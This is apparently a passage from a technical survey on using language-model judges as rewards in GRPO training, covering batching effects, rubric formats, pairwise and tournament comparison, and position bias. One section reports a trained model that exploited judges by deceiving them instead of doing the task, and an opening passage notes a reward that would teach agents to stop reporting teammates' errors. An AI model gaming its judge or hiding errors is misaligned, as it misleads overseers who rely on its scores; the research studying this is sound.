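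Judges can also agree because they all answer the same badly chosen question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that looked for false claims by a team of AI agents and counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. The same problem appeared in the labels of three capable judges when the researchers scored them the same way. Using this count as a training reward would teach agents to stop reporting each other's errors.

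### Training against judges with exploitable errors

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains against a judge for a long time. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. They then trained three language models against these judges with GRPO. The reward was the expected score under the judge's probabilities, so the judges that scored directly had almost no sampling noise.

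Every model trained against a direct-scoring judge eventually exploited it. The judge's scores rose, in most cases to the maximum, while gpt-oss-120b's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the exploitation but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set predicted these results poorly. A direct-scoring judge with 14 billion parameters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878, but models trained against it exploited it. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters had a lower alpha of 0.859, but models trained against it kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b. The same 4-billion-parameter judge, trained without first copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, still had an alpha of 0.851, yet models exploited it too. The test set contained ordinary answers, whereas training pushes models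 toward unusual answers that the judge overrates.

The apparent success with reasoning judges was also misleading. Only by reading 100 outputs from one of these models did Liu and colleagues discover that it consistently got high scores by deceiving the judge instead of doing the task. This also worked on gpt-oss-120b, even after they rewrote that judge's instructions to prevent it. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with different prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. These are older judges, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but here a second and a third judge shared the weakness that the model had learned to exploit.

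## Many separate items or criteria in one judge call

A judge's verdict can also depend on what else is in its prompt. Every judge call repeats the same instructions, so developers often save money by putting many items into one call and asking for a separate verdict on each. The items may be outputs for different prompts, claims from one report, or criteria from one rubric. In this section, "batch" means the items in one prompt, not the requests a server processes together.

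Batching assumes that the judge is separable. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call a judge separable if its verdict on an item doesn't depend on the other items in the prompt or on the item's position among them. Nothing in the design of a language model guarantees this. When the judge writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, its context contains the other 24 items and its first eleven verdicts, and either can influence the twelfth. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem across calls, when a score from an earlier evaluation stays in the judge's context.

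### How often a new batch changes the verdict

Xie and Alanwar had language models judge 2,000 items for each of three tasks. The models rated how harmful social-media comments were, graded short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and guessed the star ratings of reviews. The researchers converted each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the answer was correct. They then put the same items into new random batches of 25 and counted how many decisions changed. For comparison, they made trivial changes to the prompt, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction.

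| Task | Size of judge (parameters) | Decisions changed by new batches | Decisions changed by a trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 4–9 billion | 13–16% | 4–7% |
| Short answers | 4–9 billion | 11–22% | 4–8% |
| Star ratings | 4–9 billion | 3–4% | 1–2% |
| Harmful comments | 14–32 billion | 8–15% | 3–6% |
| Short answers | 14–32 billion | 6–11% | 2–5% |

The judges always picked the most probable token, so their verdicts did not vary because of random sampling. In one case, Qwen3-4B marked a student's answer correct when it graded the answer alone, partially correct in two random batches and correct in a third. It assigned a probability of at least 0.85 to its verdict each time.

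Smaller batches helped only a little. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on comments and short answers differed from those the judge made on single items, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items. A judge's confidence only partly predicted which decisions would change. Among items a judge was sure about when it saw them alone, 6% to 21% still got different decisions in two sets of random batches.

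Decisions about whether a review was good or bad were much more stable with star ratings because the task is easy. The smaller judges separated good reviews from bad ones almost perfectly, and few reviews were close to the line between three and four stars. But new batches still changed the star rating for 16% to 21% of reviews, usually to a neighbouring rating on the same side of that line. GRPO would use the rating rather than the decision, so these changes could still affect training even when the task is easy.

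#### Why accuracy barely changes

Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Batching changed the smaller judges' AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on comments and short answers. It raised the larger judges' AUROC on harmful comments, partly because those judges had given many comments the same rating when they rated them one at a time.

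Accuracy can stay the same while many decisions change, because a judge can make equally many mistakes on different items. If e_A and e_B are the error rates in two sets of batches, and e_AB is the share of items that the judge gets wrong in both, the share of decisions that differ is

$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$$

Suppose a judge is wrong on 25% of items both times. None of its decisions differ if the mistakes fall on the same items, and half differ if the mistakes fall on entirely different items.

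*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) found the same with models that score several search results in one prompt. Five trained scorers ranked almost equally well, but when the researchers reordered the passages, the sets that passed a score threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84 (1 means identical sets).

#### Why small shifts flip many decisions

A shift in score changes a decision only if the item's score is close enough to the threshold. The number of such items grows with the size of the shift, while the variance the shift adds grows with its square, so a source of small shifts can change many decisions while adding very little variance.

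Xie and Alanwar make this precise with a model in which each decision depends on whether a normally distributed score is above a threshold. Let D be the share of the score's variance that comes from the batch. With the threshold at the median, the share of decisions that differ between two random batches is

$$F = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

The share of decisions that differ is 4.5% if the batch contributes 1% of the variance and 14.4% if it contributes 10%. For the smaller judges on comments and short answers, the estimates of D ranged from 0.06 to 0.24.

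A batch effect that contributes 1% of the variance within a group would hardly change the advantages when the reward is a fine-grained score, but it reverses some verdicts when the developer converts that score to pass or fail.

### Order, position and membership

To find out what causes the changes, Xie and Alanwar altered one part of the batch at a time. They reordered an item's neighbours while keeping its own position, reordered the whole batch, or replaced the neighbours. For the smaller judges on comments and short answers, the order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69% of the batch variance and the item's own position for 9% to 32%. The choice of neighbours accounted for 11% to 22% in the most precise test. The rest came from position and the choice of neighbours acting together.

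A developer can average out the effects of order and position by judging the same batch in several random orders and taking a majority vote, but this doesn't remove the effect of batch membership, since each item's neighbours stay the same. Votes over five orders left 60% to 69% of the differences between two sets of batches, and votes over nine left 52% to 60%. Nine orders also require nine times as many judge calls, which may cancel the saving from batching.

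Drawing new neighbours for each vote also averages out the effect of which items share a batch, but it doesn't reproduce the decisions the judge makes on each item alone. A single batch disagreed with those decisions on 11% to 20% of items, and the majority over fifteen random batches still disagreed on 8% to 18%. Batching therefore shifts some verdicts consistently as well as adding random variation. The single-item verdict isn't always better, though. In four of the ten combinations of judge and task, the majority over fifteen batches matched the human label on more than half of the items where the two disagreed.

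#### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

Xie and Alanwar also stopped the smaller judges just before they wrote the verdict on one item and swapped in material from a batch where that item had different neighbours. Swapping only the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, swapping only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%, and swapping both changed 9% to 22%. The two effects overlap, since together they changed no more decisions than either could alone. Some of the changes may come from the mismatch between texts and verdicts that these edits create.

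The content of the earlier verdicts matters as well as their presence. Lowering each of them by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions. The first item in a batch, which has no earlier verdicts, was the most stable. Reordering the other items changed 4% of decisions in the first position, compared with about 10% to 12% in the later positions tested.

### Several criteria of one rubric

Putting all the criteria of a rubric into one call is a milder form of batching, because the judge reads only one rollout. But its verdict on one criterion can still influence the next. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, avoids this by judging each of a task's fifteen criteria in a separate call. The judge never sees the other criteria, so success on one can't lead it to overlook a failure on another.

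*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares the two approaches in GRPO training on medical and scientific questions. The two question types, two small models being trained, and two judges (Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B) give eight settings. The paper measures accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings, and it lowered agreement between repeated calls in seven.

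The damage was much greater with the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B. In one call, it accepted more criteria at every position in the list, especially near the beginning and middle, which also produced ties. When it scored Qwen3-1.7B's science answers, the share of tied pairs within a group rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the share of groups in which every answer got the same reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. With GPT-OSS-20B, these shares rose only from 28.9% to 35.9% and from 4.3% to 7.6%.

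Putting all the criteria in one call had a limited effect on the trained models, which scored higher in six of sixteen comparisons and lower in ten, mostly by small margins. Even in the run where a third of the groups produced no signal, the score on the matching science test fell only from 0.516 to 0.494. When the model being trained had 7 billion parameters, each approach scored higher in two of four comparisons. A developer with a capable judge may therefore lose little by using one call, but a small judge can waste a large share of the rollouts.

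#### Evidence from other benchmarks

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger advantage for separate calls. When it reasoned before each verdict, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria) of 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole checklist in one call. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%.

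The way they built the test probably exaggerates this gap. They had four judges read whole checklists and kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed, so the test contains only cases that had already proved hard to judge in that format. For many of these criteria, the label they counted as correct was the verdict the same judges agreed on after a second look.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used human judgments instead. Three inexpensive 2026 judges assessed 5,003 output-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks, divided into nine sets. They assessed each pair once in a separate call and once in a call containing the output's whole rubric. Accuracy differed significantly in four of the 27 comparisons, with two favouring the whole rubric and two favouring separate calls. In another 16, the difference was reliably under five points.

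Individual verdicts changed much more than accuracy did:

| Judge | Cost of separate calls, relative to one call | Verdicts changed by switching format | Verdicts changed by repeating the same whole-rubric call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.82 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.79 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.23 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The last column comes from about a tenth of the outputs. Even within that subset, switching format changed more verdicts than repeating the call, by 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points. The runs in the two formats were eight days apart, so changes on the providers' side may explain part of the difference.

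Both gains from the whole-rubric format were on essays by language learners, which Luna and Gemini scored much lower than the human raters did. The format made both judges somewhat less harsh. GRPO would cancel a constant harshness anyway, so part of this gain might not carry over to training.

### The case for batching

The saving can be large when the instructions are long and the items are short. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify 3,962 tweets that people had already labelled. For six of the models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within two percentage points of accuracy with one, and token costs fell by more than 80%. Asking for up to ten classifications of each tweet also worked well for seven of the eight models.

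Batching can even improve accuracy. Several models got better at identifying a tweet's topic in larger batches, and Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing other tweets helped the models judge the boundaries between categories. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on social-science texts and found that, in more than half of the configurations, some larger batch size was more accurate than one text per call.

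The larger risk in these studies was that the judge would stop returning usable answers. With 250 or more tweets per prompt, two small OpenAI models lost up to 36 percentage points of accuracy, partly because their output was malformed. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) found that putting ten items in each prompt changed models' average classification scores by only −0.025 to +0.010. But on one task with long instructions, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of the items.

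These results are good evidence for using batches to estimate totals, such as the share of tweets on a topic, where errors on single items largely cancel. They are less informative about training, because Pipal and colleagues used a single random order of the tweets and couldn't see whether another order would have changed the verdicts. They also measured accuracy over all items together, not within groups.

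### What batching does to a prompt group

Suppose a judge scores eight equally good rollouts of one prompt in eight different batches, giving four of them a 7 and the other four an 8. GRPO then gives the first four an advantage of −1 and the others +1, although the scores differ only because of the other items in each batch.

The batch effect therefore adds to the noise within the group. If it has variance σ_b², the within-group reliability becomes

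$$R=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

where σ_t² is the within-group signal and σ_e² is the judge noise. A batch effect that looks small over all items can be large here. Suppose the batch contributes 10% of the variance over all items and the judge has no other noise. If 80% of the remaining variance is between prompts, stable differences between rollouts of the same prompt make up only 18% of the total. The reliability over all items is 0.90, but within groups it is 0.18/0.28, or 0.64.

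Sorting the outputs before dividing them into batches can make this worse. In experiments with search results, Frohmann and colleagues split 100 passages, sorted by estimated relevance, into five consecutive batches of 20. The batches differed in average quality, which made scores hard to compare between them. Distributing the passages in turn, so that every batch contained a similar mix, raised ranking quality by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who batches rollouts should likewise mix prompts and quality levels at random. This removes consistent differences between batches, but each rollout's score is still subject to the random effect of the other rollouts in its batch.

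Batching the criteria of a rubric has a different effect, because each rollout still has its own call. If every call lists the criteria in the same order, a judge that is too lenient on the early ones is lenient for the whole group, and most of the error cancels. But earlier verdicts can also influence later ones, and that error doesn't cancel. If the judge fails a rollout on the first criterion and becomes stricter on the rest, that rollout loses more than it should compared with the others. Errors on different criteria are then correlated, which makes averaging over a rubric less effective.

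### Testing a batch size on stored rollouts

Re-scoring can show whether a batch size is safe only if the developer draws new batches. If the developer reuses the same batches, each rollout keeps the same neighbours and position, so the batch effect repeats and looks like signal. In the example above, a judge at temperature 0 would appear to have a within-group reliability of 1 instead of 0.64.

A developer can use the stored rollouts that Chen and colleagues' method for choosing Thomson's judges requires, and test each batch size as follows:

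1. Score every rollout alone, twice.
2. Put the rollouts into batches in the same way that training will, and score them.
3. Send exactly the same batches again.
4. Draw new random batches and score the rollouts a third time.
5. Subtract each group's mean from every set of scores, and correlate the sets.

The reliability without batching, R₁, is the correlation between two sets of scores from judging each item alone. The reliability with batching, R_k, is the correlation between scores from judging the same items in different batches of k. If repeating the same batches gives a much higher correlation than regrouping the items into new ones, the difference comes from the batch effect.

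The developer should also correlate the single-item scores with the batched ones. If batching adds only random variation, this correlation should be about √(R₁R_k), or 0.69 for reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that batching consistently changes which rollouts the judge prefers, and more votes would not restore the single-item order. The developer would then need expert ratings to decide which order is better. The comparison should also include the share of tied pairs and the number of missing verdicts.

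If batching adds only random variation, the best choice is the one that gives the highest number of rollouts multiplied by reliability for a given amount of compute, as with repeated calls. Suppose generating a rollout takes as much compute as judging it in its own call, and batching cuts the judging compute by 70%. The total per rollout falls from 2 units to 1.3, so batching is worthwhile if it keeps more than 65% of the reliability. If the rollout is an agent run that takes 16 times as much compute as a judge call, the total falls only from 17 units to 16.3, and batching has to keep more than about 96%.

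### Cached prefixes

Prompt caching can provide much of the saving without putting items together. The provider stores its processing of the opening part of a prompt, or prefix, and charges less when later calls begin with the same text. Let S be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, L the number in one item, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. Xie and Alanwar compare the input cost per item:

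$$\text{one item per call, cached: } cS+L \qquad\qquad \text{batch of } k \text{, not cached: } \frac{S}{k}+L$$

Single-item calls are cheaper per item than batches of k items when cached tokens cost less than 1/k of the normal price. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 300 tokens per item and cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, a single-item call costs as much as 500 uncached tokens. A batch of five costs 700 per item, and a batch of 25 costs 380. Without caching, a single-item call would cost 2,300. Some commercial providers cache only prefixes above a minimum length of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. Developers who run their own judge can reuse prefixes of any length at almost no cost.

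For caching to work, the shared text has to come first. For rollouts of one prompt, the instructions, the prompt and the rubric should come before the rollout. For separate calls on the criteria of one rubric, the rollout should come before the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion before the output, so almost all of the caching applied to the fixed instructions, and Luna processed each output again for every criterion. Even so, caching reduced the cost of separate calls with Luna from 2.36 to 1.82 times the cost of whole-rubric calls. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of the judge's output, which made up more than half of the bill for all three judges.

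Developers who control the judge model can also restrict its attention so that each item and its verdict depend only on the shared instructions and that item. Other items in the prompt then can't affect the verdict, provided position labels don't affect it either. Alternatively, developers can train the judge to give each item the same score in different orders, as Frohmann and colleagues did. On search results, one pass of their trained scorer gave more stable selections than averaging ten passes of an untrained one, although order still had some effect.

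## Several rollouts or images of one prompt in one judge call

When a judge call contains rollouts of different prompts, unrelated outputs can influence each verdict. If it contains only rollouts of the same prompt, the judge can directly compare the outputs that GRPO will compare anyway. This could separate rollouts that tie when the judge scores them alone, as Landesberg found for pairs of answers. However, the judge has more to read in each call, and it may favour an output because of its position in the list.

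### Calls per group

Pointwise scoring takes G calls for a group of G rollouts. In pairwise comparison, the usual reward is the win rate, the share of the other rollouts in its group that a rollout beats:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[\,i\text{ beats }j\,]$$

A tie counts as half a win. In joint ranking, the judge sees the whole group in one call and orders the rollouts or scores each one. The developer can attach images separately or tile them into one labelled grid. The grid is simple but leaves fewer pixels for each image.

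A knockout tournament lies between these extremes. The judge compares rollouts in pairs, only the winners go on to the next round, and a rollout's reward is the number of rounds it wins.

| Method | Judge calls | Calls for G = 8 | Rollouts read for G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | G | 8 | 8 |
| Every pair once | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 56 |
| Every pair in both orders | G(G − 1) | 56 | 112 |
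| One knockout tournament in pairs | G − 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Joint ranking | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Pointwise scoring, then one grid | G + 1 | 9 | 16 |

### A simple model of shared shifts

One argument for joint judging is that a judge may be strict on one call and lenient on the next. A simple, idealised model shows how much this could matter in theory.

Suppose each call adds one random shift, with variance σ_c², to all the scores it produces. The developer splits a group at random into calls of k rollouts. The variance of the scores in a group equals half the squared difference between two scores, averaged over all pairs. If two rollouts share a call, the shift cancels in their difference. If they don't, the two shifts contribute σ_c² to that average. Each rollout has G − 1 others in its group, and G − k of them are in other calls, so the shifts add

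$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{G-k}{G-1}$$

to the within-group variance. In a group of eight, this is σ_c² for pointwise scoring, 0.86σ_c² for two rollouts per call, 0.57σ_c² for four and zero for all eight. Scoring rollouts two at a time therefore removes little of the shift. (Asking which of the two is better removes it completely, because the judge then reports only a comparison.)

However, the judge may score each rollout less accurately when it has to read more of them. Suppose the within-group signal has variance 1, and a pointwise score has shift variance 0.5 and rollout-specific noise variance 0.5. The table shows the within-group reliability if the rollout-specific noise grows by a fixed percentage for each rollout added to the call.

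| Rollouts per call | No growth | 10% per added rollout | 20% per added rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Showing all eight rollouts is best below the break-even point of one-seventh (about 14%), and showing one is best above it. An intermediate number can be best only if the noise grows slowly at first and then faster as more are shown, which is plausible for a judge that handles four images well but not eight.

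A judge may also score each rollout relative to the others in the same call, so a middling answer scores higher next to weak ones. This is mostly harmless if the whole group is in one call. If the judge subtracts a fraction c of the other rollouts' average quality from each score, the difference between any two scores grows by the same factor, 1 + c/(G − 1), and GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the standard deviation. If the group is split between calls, a rollout's score can rise or fall depending on which other rollouts are in its call.

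### Pairwise comparison of images

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested separate scores against pairwise comparison on images and videos that people had already compared. This table shows how often Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open-weight judge, agreed with the human choice.

| Test | Separate scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, GenAI-Bench | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Image editing, GenAI-Bench | 73.4% | 83.9% |
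| Image editing, EditScore-Bench | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Video generation, GenAI-Bench | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Video generation, VideoGen-RewardBench | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Pairwise verdicts were also more repeatable. Over five runs on four sets of prompts, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 to 0.86 for pairwise comparison and 0.52 to 0.73 for preferences derived from separate scores.

Pairwise comparison helped less when the judge had been trained to score images. It raised the accuracy of UnifiedReward, a fine-tuned version of the same model, from 64.2% to 67.0% on image generation but lowered it from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench. Pairwise comparison may mainly help judges that have never learned to use a scale consistently.

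How the judge handles ties matters as much as the format. When Li and colleagues allowed ties, the judge declared one in nearly 40% of the pairs where people had a clear preference, and its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9%. Forcing a choice raised this to 83.9%. To avoid false preferences, GenArena judges each pair twice, swapping the images the second time, and records a tie if the answers conflict. This catches a judge that always picks the first image. It is weaker against random guessing, because two random answers agree half the time, so half the pairs of equally good images would still get a winner.

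#### Win rates as a reward

Wang and colleagues developed Pref-GRPO, which trains on win rates, to stop image generators from exploiting tiny score differences. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with eight images per prompt. On UniGenBench, which tests how well images follow detailed prompts, the model scored 61.30 before training, 63.62 after training on separate scores from UnifiedReward and 69.46 after training on win rates. The largest gains over separate scores were in rendering text (from 34.44 to 47.13) and in prompts that need logical reasoning (from 32.05 to 44.09).

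Part of this gain may come from a better judge. The win rates came from UnifiedReward-Think and the separate scores came from a different model, so the experiment changed both the judge and the format.

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread a group's rewards from 0 to 1, so GRPO no longer divides by a tiny standard deviation. This is true, but equally good images can still get large advantages. If a judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7, up to 1, and their advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53 however small the real differences are. Win rates help if the judge orders images correctly more often when it compares them than when it scores them separately. Only a judge that can return ties can give every image in an equally good group an advantage of zero.

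### Comparing each rollout with a fixed reference

A developer can also compare every rollout with the same reference output. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* while training a model to vary its approach to people who ask for advice. They wanted each reply to match a human reply to the same person in how comforting it was and how much it supported a realistic, independent decision.

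In one version of the reward, a judge scored the model's reply and the human reply separately, and the training code computed the distance between the scores. In the other, the judge read both replies and estimated the differences directly, once in each order. Two judges, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, assessed six replies for each of 300 situations. With direct comparison, the correlation between the two judges' preferences within a situation was 0.71, and they agreed on which of two replies was better in 88% of pairs. With separate scores, the correlation was 0.36 and they agreed in 75% of pairs.

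One likely reason is that an error in the human reply's score affects the whole group but doesn't cancel out. Suppose the human reply deserves a 2 on one of the scales and the judge gives it a 3. A reply that scores 2 is a perfect match on that scale, but it now seems further from the human reply than one that scores 3.5. Direct comparison doesn't require a score for the human reply.

This method needs G calls, or 2G if each comparison is run in both orders, and the other rollouts can't influence the verdict. But it requires a good reference for every prompt, and the result shows only that two judges agreed. Kumar and colleagues scored the general quality of the advice separately, without a reference.

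### Tournaments

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used knockout tournaments to train Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with eight reports per prompt and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. In one design, the judge compared two reports per call, which took seven calls per tournament. In the other, it received four reports per call and picked two to advance, which took three calls. Yang and colleagues reshuffled the reports before each round, ran the tournament several times, and added up the wins.

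The draw adds noise even with a perfect judge. In a tournament of pairs, the second-best report meets the best one in the first round one time in seven and gets no points. Two such tournaments with the same perfect judge produce scores that correlate at only 0.75. With four reports per call, the best two always reach the end and the correlation is 0.87, although the scores can never separate those two. Repeating the tournament reduces this noise in the same way as repeating judge calls. Four repeats raise the reliability to 0.92 for pairs and 0.96 for fours.

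The scores below are from Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports.

| Repeats | Pairs, 600 steps | Fours, 600 steps | Pairs, 1,100 steps | Fours, 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 48.79 | 50.20 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 49.99 | 52.96 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 42.60 | 47.81 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 49.90 | 55.04 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 41.17 | 53.84 | 55.09 |

Judging four reports per call gave better results than judging pairs in five of the ten comparisons. These included both comparisons with a single tournament, as expected from the calculation above, but the other eight show no clear pattern. With pairs, the score was 6 points lower with four repeats than with three at step 600 and 7 points higher at step 1,100, although the extra repeat can only make the reward more precise. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance differences between runs are probably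 large enough to hide any effect of the number of reports per call.

Comparing every pair scored 46.25 and then 50.57, while ordinary GRPO with one overall score per report scored 38.60 and then 32.14. This gap is not strong evidence for comparison, because a method that standardises separate rubric scores before adding them reached 50.71 after 1,100 steps, slightly more than comparing every pair. The best tournaments scored over 55, but they were the best of ten settings on the same benchmark. The judge that supplied the training rewards also graded these results, so part of the gain could come from fitting the reports to that judge.

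### Joint ranking

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) used joint ranking for image questions with known answers. The trained model often reached the right answer through reasoning that contradicted it, such as deriving −11 and then answering 10. A program therefore checked each of the eight answers, and a judge, gpt-oss-20b, ranked the correct ones together in one call, with ties allowed. Each correct rollout earned one point for every other correct rollout it beat and half a point for every tie, and its total was divided by the number of comparisons. If the judge puts A first, B and C joint second, and D last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The training code then subtracted the average score from each score and added the result to the reward for a correct answer.

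Jia and colleagues took eight rollouts for each of 500 prompts and re-scored them four times. The average variance of a rollout's reward was 0.026 with pointwise scoring and 0.016 with joint ranking. Joint ranking therefore reduced judge noise, but this doesn't establish that it was more reliable, because the two methods spread rewards differently across their scales and the study reports no within-group signal. For example, halving every pointwise score would cut its variance by three-quarters without changing the advantages.

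If the judge ranks eight correct rollouts without ties, the scores are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a variance of 0.122. With a noise variance of 0.016, the reliability would be 0.87. Pointwise scoring, with a noise variance of 0.026, would match that only if the scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.45. Such a wide spread is unlikely for eight correct solutions scored from 0 to 1, so joint ranking may well have been more reliable here.

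A wrong answer always gets a ranking reward of zero. If the average variance includes wrong answers, and half the answers were wrong, the noise among the ranked rollouts would be 0.032 and the reliability would be lower. Ties would also reduce the signal.

The training results favour joint ranking. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 47.4% with correctness rewards alone, 52.3% with pointwise judging added and 54.7% with joint ranking. These figures count only answers with consistent reasoning. Three other ways of turning the ranking into scores also beat pointwise judging, the lowest at 53.2%. This comparison also changes more than the format, because the ranking reward only redistributes credit among correct answers, whereas the pointwise score is an extra reward of up to 1 that a wrong answer can also earn.

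### Re-scoring images on a grid

In *Stable-Layers*, Rowles, Boss and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split a picture into layers that a designer can edit separately, such as a person, a bridge and the background. Gemini 3 Flash first scored each result pointwise on five criteria. It then received the whole group on one numbered grid, along with the first scores and instructions to score the results relative to one another and spread the scores out. Training used only the second set of scores.

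Widening all the gaps between scores by the same factor would have no effect, because GRPO cancels any change of scale. The grid can help only by breaking ties, changing the order or changing the relative size of the gaps. Showing the judge its first scores may limit how far it corrects them.

Rowles and colleagues trained one model with the grid step and one without it. They tested both on 480 images, measuring the quality of the background layer and the average number of blank or hazy layers.

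| Training step | Quality without grid | Quality with grid | Bad layers without grid | Bad layers with grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 1.008 | 1.008 |
| 40 | 0.585 | 0.595 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| 80 | 0.560 | 0.590 | 0.346 | 0.560 |
| 120 | 0.564 | 0.598 | 0.298 | 0.500 |
| 160 | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.392 | 0.627 |
| 200 | 0.587 | 0.637 | 0.658 | 0.398 |

Background quality ended above its starting value with the grid and below it without the grid. The grid gave no such advantage for bad layers, which were fewer in the run without it at steps 80, 120 and 160. Rowles and colleagues conclude that separate scores are enough to catch obvious faults and that comparison helps with finer differences. This is a sensible reading, but it rests on one pair of runs.

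The grid may also have left out information the judge needed. As the paper describes it, each cell contains the recombined picture, not the separate layers, although the judge is told to assess whether objects are whole and whether layers are hazy. The cells are at most 320 pixels wide, so each has about a quarter of the pixels of the 640-pixel training images. Shrinking 1,024-pixel images to this cell size would remove about 90% of their pixels, which could hide a malformed hand or misspelled text.

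### Order and position

Joint judging also adds a source of error that pointwise scoring doesn't have. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) gave vision-language models three or four images made for the same prompt and asked them to choose the best. The 300 prompts described culturally specific scenes, such as a Chilean family lunch. Seo showed the models each set in three orders and compared their choices with human ratings from 0 to 1.

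| | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the first image (27.8% expected by chance) | 48.8% | 27.3% |
| Changed its choice when the order changed | 59.7% of prompts | 43.0% of prompts |
| Gain in human rating over a random choice | 0.039 | 0.097 |

The larger judge had no clear preference for the first image, but it still changed its choice on 43% of prompts. Checking how often a judge picks each position therefore isn't enough to show that order doesn't matter. The judges always picked the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. The changes also occurred when the images differed more in quality. The 4-billion-parameter judge changed its choice on 53.6% of the prompts where the human ratings were furthest apart, compared with 62.8% of those where they were closest together.

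More capable judges also depend on order. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cut the results of two to four competing methods out of figures in computer vision papers. They put the results side by side in one image and asked judges which was best on a stated criterion, such as sharpness. Judges picked the same result in every order on between 20.4% (Gemma-4-E4B) and 64.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of questions, compared with 13.8% for random choices. Yet averaging over all the orders changed each judge's accuracy by less than four percentage points, so testing accuracy in only one order would have missed the problem.

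The criterion also had little effect on the same six judges. When Vu and colleagues replaced the question with "Which output is better overall?", the judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. A developer who runs a separate comparison for each criterion may therefore get nearly the same ranking every time.

#### Position bias in a prompt group

If the developer shuffles the rollouts before each call, a judge's preference for the first position adds noise but doesn't push the model in any consistent direction. Presenting rollouts in the order they arrive is riskier, because many training systems generate them in parallel and short ones tend to finish first. If the judge prefers the first position, training will then reward short answers.

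Judging the group in several orders reduces the error. If the developer uses G orders, shifting every rollout by one place each time, each rollout appears in every position once, and averaging the scores cancels any fixed bonus for a position. Using one order and its reverse takes only two calls, but it fully cancels only a bonus that rises or falls evenly along the list. If only the first position gets a bonus, the first and last rollouts each keep half of it.

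Majority votes over different orders had mixed results. In Seo's test, voting over three orders raised the smaller judge's gain from 0.039 to 0.065. In Vu and colleagues' test, voting over all orders did worse than using a single order for five of the six judges, partly because tied votes were counted as wrong. In training, averaging ranks or scores avoids this problem.

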